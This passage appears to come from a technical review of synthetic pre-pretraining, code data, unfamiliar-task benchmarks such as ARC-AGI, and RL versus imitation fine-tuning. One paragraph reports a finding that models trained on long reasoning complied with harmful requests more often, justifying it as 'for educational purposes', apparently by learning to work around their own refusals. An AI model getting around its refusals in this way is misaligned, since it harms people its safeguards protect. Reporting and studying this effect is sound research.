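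The gains in reasoning were small. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model with the automaton stage solved 37.9% within 32 attempts and 4.4% on a single attempt, compared with 36.6% and 3.8% for the ordinary model. It did not improve significantly over the ordinary model on the programming test HumanEval. On BigBench-Lite, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, success within four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, but success on the first attempt went from 15.4% to 15.0%. A model can gain on four attempts just by giving more varied answers, so that rise isn't clear evidence of better reasoning.

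The best kind of automaton depended on the text the model trained on next. The least compressible automata, whose data gzip reduced to more than 50% of its original size, worked best for web text, while the 30–40% band worked best for code. Code is also more compressible than web text: gzip reduces it to about 32% of its size, compared with 60–70% for web text and mathematics. Lee and colleagues propose matching the complexity of the artificial data to that of the target text. This is plausible, but they compared the bands in detail on only two kinds of text.

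More complicated automata weren't always better. As the amount of automaton data increased, the benefit levelled off for automata with ten or fifteen states per cell but kept growing for those with two.

### Parts of the network that carry the benefit

Besides attention layers, a transformer has feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Researchers can find out which kind of layer accounts for the benefit of the first stage of training by keeping one kind after that stage and resetting the other to random weights.

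Shinnick and colleagues trained a tiny two-layer network to repeat its input, then trained it to retrieve an item from a long list. Retrieval accuracy was 18.8% when they kept all the weights from the first stage and 99.0% when they kept only the attention layers, so the feed-forward layers had probably learned something specific to repeating that interfered with retrieval. The researchers also combined attention layers from a network trained to remove duplicates with feed-forward layers from one trained on a simple cellular automaton. After further training on each task, the combined network scored between 80% and 99% on retrieval, sorting and two kinds of addition. Networks pretrained in only one of these ways did badly on at least one of the four tasks.

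In the neural automaton experiments, Lee and colleagues lost the most benefit when they reset the attention layers, for both web text and code. Keeping the feed-forward layers made results worse on web text and hardly mattered for code. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used data from simple algorithms, such as sorting a list or merging two lists, and found that attention layers mattered more for code and feed-forward layers more for ordinary language. Which layers matter most therefore seems to depend on both the artificial data and the target.

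Lee and colleagues also looked for *induction heads*. If a sequence contains A followed by B, and later A again, an induction head looks back at B, which helps the model predict that B will come next. The researchers set a threshold that only 1% of heads in untrained networks would pass. In networks trained on automata, 22 times as many passed. This is direct evidence that training on automata teaches a model a way of using context. But the comparison was with untrained networks, and models can also learn induction heads from text, so training on automata may only have helped the model develop them sooner.

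### Computer code in pretraining

Code contains some language, in comments and meaningful variable names, but it is mostly unlike the questions in a reading or reasoning test. Developers have included more of it in training data over time. It made up 4.5% of the data for Meta's Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3.

In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained 64 models to measure how training on code affects performance on other tasks. They trained one model, with 470 million weights, on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion tokens that were 90% text. Its average score on 11 tests of reasoning in ordinary language was 8.8% higher than that of a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text alone, though it trained on less than half as much text. A model that started on an equal mix of code and text scored 8.2% higher than the text-only model on reasoning and about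 4% higher on factual questions. These are relative gains, so 8.2% would raise a score of 50% to about 54%. Models with 2.8 billion weights showed the same trends.

The effect on factual knowledge is less certain. In one of the paper's comparisons, the model that started on mixed data was 21% ahead of the one that started on code, but other figures in the paper imply a lead of only about 4%. Code quality also mattered. Replacing web code with Python problems whose solutions had passed formal checks raised reasoning scores by 9%.

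Stern and colleagues found no such benefit from a short code stage. Models trained on code for the first 1% or 5% of the computing budget didn't predict text significantly better than models trained only on text. In the smallest experiment, using 1% of the budget for code raised the average score on 22 benchmarks from 0.088 to 0.104. But using that 1% for a different collection of web text raised it to 0.106, so the gain may have had nothing to do with code. The two studies are compatible, because Aryabumi and colleagues used code for about half of their models' training.

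### A general skill or a better starting point

A first stage of training could teach a model a reusable method, such as finding which earlier token is relevant at the current step. Or it could just leave the weights at sizes that make later training smoother, in which case developers could get the same benefit by choosing better random starting weights.

Several control experiments suggest that models learn a reusable method. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the symbols in their artificial sequences, small models lost their whole advantage on algorithmic tasks. Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys any circuits. This removed most of the benefit for retrieval and addition, but part of the benefit survived for sorting and predicting language, so weight size seems to matter for those tasks.

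Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on a language model with 400 million weights. Its perplexity was 17.83 from an ordinary start and 16.32 when it was first trained on automata. Two substitutes for the automaton training helped much less. Random weights with the same basic statistics as the automaton-trained ones gave 17.77, and a published recipe for imitating trained attention patterns gave 17.81.

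But these substitutes concern the layers that the model keeps after the first stage. It does not keep its *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network, because automata and text use different tokens. The researchers replace the embeddings with random ones before text training begins.

Stern and colleagues repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments and got a 5.4% improvement from training on automata. They then made the random starting values of the embeddings fifty times smaller. This alone improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and training on automata no longer made a measurable difference. Training on automata may therefore have helped mainly by making the network cope better with badly scaled embeddings. Stern and colleagues didn't readjust the amount of automaton data for the new starting values, so automata might still provide some benefit.

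Artificial data helped when text was scarce. With 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, both brackets and automata improved models with 336 million weights, even compared with the best starting weights tested. With a billion tokens, the advantage over the best ordinary model was gone. This suggests that artificial data teaches something useful, but that a model soon learns it from text anyway.

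In those experiments, the artificial data was used in addition to the text training. When Stern and colleagues held total computation fixed, using part of it on artificial data never gave a lower loss than using all of it on text. This was true even when only 100 million tokens of text were available and had to be repeated during training. Brackets and automata also gave no benefit to a model with 881 million weights trained on 50 billion tokens.

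Performance on the brackets, automata and code from the first stage started to decline as soon as text training began. A model could forget the details of automata while keeping a more general method, so the decline doesn't prove that it lost everything useful. Making artificial data 5% of every batch throughout training prevented the forgetting, but did not reliably improve predictions of text.

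Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) report more positive results in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained models with 500 million to 3 billion weights on crossing brackets first, then on one of four mixtures of text. In 9 of the 12 combinations of model size and mixture, the average score on ten benchmarks rose by at least 0.6 points. A first stage of the same length on ordinary text had little effect on the score. In a longer run, a 3-billion-weight model that began with brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while one trained without brackets scored 62.0 after 84 billion. With 7 billion weights, the average gain was 0.6 points.

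Hu and colleagues had attributed the benefit of brackets partly to grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that grammar scores improved consistently in only one of the 12 combinations, but in all 12 the models got better at repeating a list from earlier in a passage. The benchmarks with the most consistent gains also depended on earlier text. Automata, which require a model to look back at the previous grid, helped about as much as brackets. Training first on removing duplicates from a list, which only requires remembering which symbols have appeared, lowered the average score by 7.2 points. These results fit the idea that the models learn to retrieve information from earlier in a text. But Jiang and colleagues had found that the duplicate-removal task helped with language, so the details of training must matter too.

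Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026), Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues report that training first on music, artificial grammars or automata lowered the loss on language compared with a random start, but did not consistently improve scores on linguistic tests. Using more language data was also more efficient. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), a small model trained first on data generated through self-play learned text, images and audio faster. An advantage across such different data could come from a general method or from better-scaled weights.

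Yamaguchi and colleagues set the random starting weights the same way throughout and ran most configurations only once. Nobody has yet tested whether their benchmark gains would remain after the change in embeddings that removed the advantage of automata.

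## Tests built to be unfamiliar, 2019 to 2026

When researchers train a model on brackets or automata, they can ensure that the test answers are not in its training data. Commercial models have already been trained on much of the internet, so researchers who study them look instead for test tasks that need a common method but that people have rarely written about.

### A known procedure with a changed convention

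In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues kept the procedure for a task but changed a convention, such as the base used for addition. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base ten but 100 in base nine, where the digits stop at 8 and nine is written as 10. The right-hand column, 7 + 2, comes to nine, so it gives 0 and carries 1. The next column, 2 + 6 + 1, also comes to nine, so it does the same. Someone who understands carrying has to change only the number at which a column overflows.

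"Reasoning or Reciting?" (2023) tested models on altered versions of 11 kinds of task. In one, the model had to work out what a Python program does if the language counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. In another, it had to judge whether a chess opening was legal after knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. GPT-4 and the other models tested did substantially worse on the altered versions, whether or not the prompt told them to reason step by step. In most cases they still beat random guessing, so they had some of the ability. They also usually passed a separate check that they understood the new convention, so misreading the instructions is unlikely to explain the drop.

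The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. A drop in accuracy on an unfamiliar version of a task means that the familiar version overstates how well a model has mastered the procedure. It doesn't prove that the model was reciting, because people also make more mistakes with unfamiliar conventions.

### Errors predicted from how common an answer is

If familiarity matters this much, errors should be predictable from how often tasks and answers appear in text. McCoy and colleagues tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They argued that a model trained to predict internet text will do better on common tasks and probable answers, even when the task doesn't depend on probability.

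One test used a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding it takes the same steps whatever the message, but GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages that were likely sequences of words and only 13% of unlikely ones.

A simple way to picture the effect is to give each possible answer a score:

score = fit to the cipher × probability as text

Suppose a model decodes slightly unreliably, so the right message fits only 20 times as well as a rival that differs by one word. If the rival is 100 times more probable as text, it comes out five times as probable overall. If better decoding makes the right message fit 1,000 times as well, it comes out ten times as probable as the rival. Better decoding reduces these errors, but the model can still get a message wrong if the message is improbable enough.

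McCoy and colleagues point out that this view also makes the models' successes more impressive, such as when a system trained to predict words decodes a cipher.

In 2024 they repeated the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It also wrote more reasoning when the task or answer was improbable. In a model that gets nearly everything right, the effect of probability might therefore show only in the length of its reasoning.

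### School problems with new numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), from researchers at Apple, used school mathematics problems from GSM8K, which had been public since 2021. The researchers turned 100 of them into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, but the strongest models' scores hardly changed. Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued in a 2025 reanalysis that chance could explain most of these drops. The new numbers also tended to be larger, which makes the arithmetic harder.

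Adding an irrelevant remark had a much bigger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five. Remarks like this lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and by 17.5% in o1-preview. In school problems nearly every number matters, so using all of them is a shortcut that usually works.

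These results come from models now two or three years old. In July 2026 OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credited GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in graph theory. Such a model should solve school problems easily, even when they include an irrelevant remark. But a near-perfect score on easy problems can't show whether the model still does worse on unfamiliar ones, so the tests have to get harder as models improve.

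### Little-used programming languages

In *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave models the harder task of writing simple programs in Brainf**k and Befunge, two languages invented largely for amusement. Brainf**k has eight single-character commands, which move along a row of cells, change a cell's value, repeat steps, or read and print characters. Befunge programs lie on a two-dimensional grid, and the computer can follow them in any of four directions. The models transferred their understanding of algorithms poorly to these languages.

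Part of the difficulty may come from the language's design rather than its unfamiliarity. To print the letter H in Brainf**k, a program has to count to 72, the letter's code, usually by adding 9 eight times. People would also find this harder than writing the same program in Python. It would be fairer to compare Python with an invented language that is just as convenient but as rare as Brainf**k.

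Han and colleagues argue that next-token pretraining ties a model's reasoning to the facts and phrases learned with it. They propose training a network by reward from the start, on artificial tasks that gradually get harder, with a short context and a separate store of facts. They point to Go, where AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself and became much stronger than its predecessor, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had first learned to imitate human games.

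The comparison with Go is imperfect. In a game between two random players, one wins, so even a beginner gets a useful reward. A network with random weights will almost never write a correct proof or program, so it would get almost no reward to learn from. The artificial tasks are meant to solve this by starting with problems that an untrained network sometimes gets right. Stern and colleagues' results on brackets and automata give some reason to doubt this approach, since the benefit of the artificial data mostly disappeared once text was plentiful. But their models learned that data by prediction, so the results don't cover training by reward.

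*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses rewards to train a model on ordinary text. The model reasons before each prediction and gets a reward if the predicted token is right. But the researchers started with a model that had already been through next-token pretraining, so they avoided the problem of training an untrained model by reward.

### Whether next-token training blocks planning

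*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that training a model to predict the next token can fail to teach it some of the steps in a task. This differs from the common argument that next-token prediction lets errors accumulate. If each step is right with probability 0.99, a hundred steps in a row are all right only 37% of the time.

Their example is a graph with several paths leading out from one starting point. The model sees all the connections in random order, along with the start and the goal, and has to write out the path between them. For example, let the start be 5, the goal be 4, and the paths be

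5 → 8 → 2 → 9

5 → 1 → 7 → 4

5 → 3 → 6 → 0

The right answer is 5, 1, 7, 4. The first step is the hard one, because 5 is connected to 8, 1 and 3, and the model can determine which to choose only by tracing the path back from 4. Each later step has only one option.

During normal training, the model predicts each token after seeing the correct ones before it. To predict 7, it is given 1 and only has to find the connection from 1 to 7. It can learn this shortcut quickly, and then the first step is the only token it still gets wrong. If it guesses among the three paths, it has a loss of log 3 ≈ 1.10 nats on that step and almost none on the others. The loss on the later tokens could have trained the model to work out the whole path in advance, but the shortcut has already removed that loss. As Rofin and colleagues' work on pre-caching would suggest, the loss on later tokens doesn't help the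 model learn a feature that those tokens don't need.

Transformers trained this way chose the right path no more often than chance, even on new graphs of the same size as those in training. Models that wrote the path backwards from the goal succeeded, because each step then has only one possible predecessor. Hiding the earlier answer tokens during training, so that the model had to predict the whole path at once, also worked in some cases.

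Frydenlund (2024) found that ordinary next-token training can solve the task when the setup is changed, for example by showing the model the same graph with several different goals (*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*). The failure therefore depends partly on how the data present the problem, and is not a general limit on next-token training. A model that reasons before answering can also trace the path back from the goal in its own text. Most commercial models are also trained with rewards, so their success at planning shows that the problem can be overcome but doesn't show what next-token prediction can do alone.

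### The ARC-AGI tests

Changing the conventions of a familiar task only tests whether a model can adjust what it already knows. In 2019 François Chollet designed ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to measure how efficiently a system learns a new rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to another grid. The puzzles rely on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so facts learned from text should help little.

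| Version | What the solver has to do | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | below 20% until 2024 | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | the same, with several rules combined | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | discover a game's rules and goal by playing | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

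The early score for the first version comes from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, and applies to most approaches researchers tried. Some later systems used *test-time training*, in which a network keeps learning from each puzzle's examples before answering it.

According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, the best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 by December 2025 was Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. The company Poetiq built a system that refines answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and it scored 54% at $30 per puzzle. The winner of that year's public competition, which limits computing power, scored 24%. The low scores of early 2025 therefore did not show that models would remain unable to combine rules.

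ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the same mechanics in harder ways. According to *Schema* (2026), the benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games that the organisers use to test commercial models, and 55 private games for the competition.

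The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a person. If h is the human number of actions on a level and a is the model's, the level score is

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

The game score is an average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the model completed. Take a game with four levels on which the human baseline is always ten actions:

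| Level | Weight | Model's actions | Level score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 1.15 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 4 | not completed | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 10, so the score is 4.95 / 10 = 49.5%, even though the model completed three of the four levels. The baseline is the second-best of ten people playing for the first time, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. A person who needs one and a half times as many actions as the baseline would score only 44%. Only actions in the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

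When the test launched in March 2026, every model scored below 1%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

### What made the games hard

Low scores on ARC-AGI-3 could come from difficulty with new rules or from difficulty reading a large grid. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five public games that replace the grids with short strings and keep the logic the same as far as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.37% on the real test, completed every level of all five. The researchers couldn't exactly copy puzzles whose logic was spatial, so the text games may have been easier in other ways. The official score also gives little credit for completing a level if it takes many actions. Still, the result suggests that the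 model could learn rules much better than 0.37% implies.

An experiment with Duke University seems to point the other way. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game using a *harness* (the software that connects a model to a test) that people had written for that game. It scored 0% on an unfamiliar game with the same kind of harness. The Decoder concludes that perception wasn't the obstacle, but a harness made for one game can also help a model perceive that game, so the two results are compatible.

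More general software can help across many games. The system in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) has agents write a game's rules as code and predict the result of each batch of actions before trying it. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% with this system and 13.3% without it. In one game, an agent replayed twenty earlier frames to check a 42-action plan and then completed all six levels. However, the system's developers could study these games in advance because they were public.

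### Why one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

A game takes many separate requests to the model, and what it remembers between them makes a large difference. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its internal reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which shortens a long history into a summary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports these results on the semi-private games:

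| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A likely explanation is that a model which discovers what a lever does, but leaves it out of its notes, has to pull the lever again. Doubling the number of actions cuts a level's score to a quarter. With the Standard harness, more reasoning raised Astra's score a lot, perhaps because Astra took better notes or could recover what it had lost. With its reasoning preserved, Astra did about equally well at every level of effort shown. More reasoning also lowered the total cost with the Standard harness, from about $48,000 at medium effort to $26,000 at maximum, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions. With the Provider Adapter harness, the cost stayed between about $17,000 and $19,000.

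The harness explains only part of the higher score, though *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) gives it the credit. The reasoning it preserves is the model's own, and it supplies no rules for the games. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got only 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with the same settings, retained reasoning and compaction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

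That 38.3% probably comes from public games. OpenAI said its scores had tripled, which fits the 13.3% on public games much better than the official 7.8% that The Decoder uses for comparison. If the score does come from public games, it can't show that Sol beat Opus 5, whose 30.2% came from the semi-private set.

Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use and that weren't developed for the test, but not software that contains knowledge of the test's format. He also acknowledges that models are harder to compare when each company uses its own settings. The Standard score is therefore better for ranking models, while the Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer could get from Astra. Human players keep their memories between moves, so comparing them with a model is fairer when the model can too.

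By ARC Prize's count, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down the game mechanics as short logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the current state. This is direct evidence that it learned rules while playing, which Chollet had set out to test.

### High scores in a public format

Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorising them, but developers can still train on similar games. Chollet reported in 2024 that OpenAI had used three-quarters of the public practice puzzles to train the version of o3 tested on ARC-AGI-1. This is permitted, and people also improve with practice, but the score then measures how well a model learns a new example of a familiar kind of task, rather than an unfamiliar kind.

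A similar question arose about Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. Anthropic has not explained the jump in the model's score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained it on labelled examples of similar puzzles or used reinforcement learning that rewarded exploration, but offers no evidence of either. ARC Prize attributes the gain to better logical reasoning. Both explanations could be true, since training on many kinds of puzzle might improve a model's reasoning.

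Guanghan Ning's private test Witness, which also uses interactive puzzle games, helps to separate them. If Opus 5 had become generally better at discovering rules, it should have improved about as much on Witness as on ARC-AGI-3. But it scored 43.4, level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

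Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though we can't tell from the test what data Anthropic used. The comparison of gains is also rough, because the two tests score games differently and a single game is weak evidence. But the model stated rules before exploring, which suggests that it recognised the type of puzzle. Recognising the type is useful, but it is different from working out the rules by playing.

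The psychologist Gary Marcus considers robustness the main open question about GPT-6 Astra. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls its symbolic models of the games impressive but expects it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He suspects that, like other recent models, it will do best in fields where answers can be verified.

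## Reinforcement learning on mathematics and its effect elsewhere, 2025 and 2026

Mathematics is the best-known field in which a program can check a model's answers. A competition problem usually has one correct answer, often a single number, so marking a million attempts takes very little computation. Mathematics therefore became the usual training material for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and the usual measure of progress in reasoning. But *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of what people ask of language models needs language skills and common sense that a mathematics test doesn't measure.

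Mathematics may also be unusually good practice for other subjects. *X-REASONER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 7 billion weights on either mathematics or medical exam questions. Training on mathematics raised the model's score on a separate health test from 47.8% to 50.7%. Medical training raised it twice as much, to 53.6%. Medical training did not improve scores in school mathematics (86.0% before, 85.7% after), though it helped slightly with mathematics problems that include pictures. The researchers suggest mathematics works well because it requires long chains of reasoning.

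### Group relative policy optimisation

Liu and colleagues used *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), as did most researchers in this dispute. Each update has four steps:

1. The current model writes a group of answers to the same problem.
2. A program checks them and gives each a reward r, usually 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each answer gets an *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group: A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
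4. Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one.

With four answers, the advantages are:

| Right answers out of four | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | no update |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
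| 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | no update | – |

A rare success or a rare failure therefore has a strong effect on the model. The model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training also makes a mistaken step more likely when the final result is right.

The model usually makes several small updates from one batch of answers. To stop it from moving too far on so little evidence, GRPO maximises, for each token,

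min(w · A, clip(w) · A)

where w is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and clip keeps w between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and a token in a right answer had a probability of 50%, the model gains nothing by raising it above 60%. An older method, *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), clips in the same way but trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead.

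### The claim that imitation memorises

In early 2025, Tianzhe Chu and colleagues concluded that supervised fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. They trained models on two tasks, then tested them with one rule changed in each. In a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave directions by compass point in training and by left and right in the test. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rules, while supervised fine-tuning made it worse.

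Huan and colleagues tested the idea on more realistic tasks. They took the base model Qwen3-14B and about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy of the model learned by GRPO, with 16 answers to each problem. Another learned to imitate correct solutions, with their reasoning, from the larger model Qwen3-32B. Both improved greatly at mathematics, from an average of 27.7% to 53.8% with reinforcement and 49.8% with imitation. They differed much more on other subjects:

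| Test | Base model | Reinforcement | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Other reasoning* | | | |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| *Non-reasoning* | | | |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
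| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up facts) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

The average on the non-reasoning tests rose from 45.7 to 53.2 with reinforcement and fell to 21.1 with imitation.

### Recomputing the Transferability Index

To compare models that had improved at mathematics by different amounts, Huan and colleagues defined a *Transferability Index*. For each group of tests, they calculate the average relative gain,

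Δ = average of (score after − score before) / score before

and then divide the gain on other tests by the gain on mathematics:

index = 100 × Δ(other tests) / Δ(mathematics)

An index of 100 means the model improved as much elsewhere as at mathematics, and a negative index means it got worse elsewhere.

Relative gains give great weight to tests on which the base model did badly. With reinforcement, ACPBench rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a gain of 511%, while GPQA rose by 15 points, a gain of 35%. ACPBench alone supplies 87% of the total gain on the other reasoning tests, and CoQA supplies 88% of the total on the non-reasoning ones. Recalculating the index from the scores above, with and without these two tests, gives:

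| | Reinforcement | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasoning, as published | 79.6 | 68.6 |
| Other reasoning, recalculated | 83.9 | 85.7 |
| Other reasoning without ACPBench | 15.0 | −0.5 |
| Non-reasoning, published and recalculated | 29.3 | −41.2 |
| Non-reasoning without CoQA | 4.6 | −37.4 |

Reinforcement still outperforms imitation, and its lead on the other reasoning tests is clearer without ACPBench. But the evidence that training on mathematics improves other abilities becomes much weaker. Without CoQA, reinforcement raised the average non-reasoning score by only four points, while imitation lowered it by thirty. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that reinforcement does less damage than imitation, and weaker evidence that its gains transfer widely.

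The index can also be high because a model learned little mathematics. Huan and colleagues trained a third copy to imitate short solutions without the long reasoning. Its average in mathematics rose only from 27.7 to 32.3, so the index divides by a very small number, and the copy's published index for other reasoning is 741.5.

Some of the changes may have little to do with reasoning. ACPBench is multiple-choice, and the base model's score of 10.7% is probably worse than guessing, so it may often have failed to answer in the expected form. HaluEval mostly needs a yes or a no, so ignorance is even less likely to explain the imitation model's 2.3%. Liu and colleagues found one possible cause. After they trained a model to imitate long reasoning, about 17% of its answers to medical questions never ended. Making it stop and answer raised its score on one medical test from 56.0% to 61.9%.

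Huan and colleagues also compared models that other developers had trained. All nine imitation models in their table had a negative index on non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six reinforcement models had a positive one. However, seven of the nine imitation models had more existing ability to lose because they started from versions already trained to follow instructions, while all the reinforcement models started from base models.

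### How far training moves a model

Huan and colleagues explain the difference by how much each method changes the model. They measured this with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two models give every token the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. On prompts from the instruction-following test, the divergence from the base model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after imitation of short solutions. They also asked the models to write a resignation email. In the reinforcement learning model's reply, 14 tokens had a different rank from the one the base model would have given them, compared with 158 in the reply from the model that had imitated long reasoning. Those 158 included many uses of "wait" and "alternatively", which don't help with a short email.

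A likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so it mostly changes the probabilities of answers the model might already have written, while imitation pushes the model towards another model's text. But the imitation run also used a learning rate fifty times higher, which could account for some of the difference.

*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained by reinforcement learning and by imitation on separate skills: calculating, listing every case, simulating a process, recalling facts and finding errors. Reinforcement learning kept these skills more even. Imitation often improved one or two but left others, such as simulation, below the base model's level. Neither method transferred well to non-reasoning tasks. The study builds on Huan and colleagues' experiment and shares an author with it, so it adds detail more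 than independent confirmation.

### Longer training and better solutions

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that earlier researchers had stopped imitation training too soon. They trained the same base model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long, checked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics, but some of its other scores had hardly moved or had fallen. Huan and colleagues, who had stopped after one and a half passes, had found much the same.

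Ren and colleagues then continued for eight passes. Scores on several other subjects fell, recovered and ended above the base model's. Programming rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, science from 44.1% to 63.3% and following instructions from 64.2% to 68.9%. HaluEval, which had collapsed in the earlier experiment, rose from 54.7% to 72.8%. (The base model's score also differs between the two studies, so they can't have run the test in the same way.)

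Answers became very long while scores dipped, then shortened as scores recovered. Early in training, the model often kept exploring approaches that didn't work. It seems to have learned to imitate careful reasoning before it could use it to solve problems.

The number of passes mattered more than the number of problems. With the same number of updates and the same batch size, training on 2,500 problems eight times gave 59.9% on the science test, while training on 20,000 problems once gave 46.8%. The best result came from training on 20,000 problems eight times, in larger batches, so variety may also help.

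The quality of the solutions also mattered. When the model imitated short human-written solutions to the same problems, some with missing steps, its programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. The score reached 40.3% with clean solutions that left out exploratory reasoning, and 55.1% with the reasoning included. Even long solutions to a simple arithmetic game improved most of the reasoning scores. A model with 1.7 billion weights, however, gained little or got worse even after long training on the good data.

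Training on the long solutions also made models comply with harmful requests more often. Of the 14-billion-weight model's replies, 67.3% contained a justification such as "for educational purposes", compared with 6.3% for the base model and 31.0% after training on the same problems without the exploratory reasoning. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including its own tendency to refuse.

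Ren and colleagues compared GRPO with imitation, using the same problems and the same number of updates. Imitation did better on all five reasoning tests, and results elsewhere were mixed. Ren and colleagues don't claim that imitation is better in general, because the two runs used different amounts of computation and GRPO depends heavily on its settings.

### Matching the number of answers

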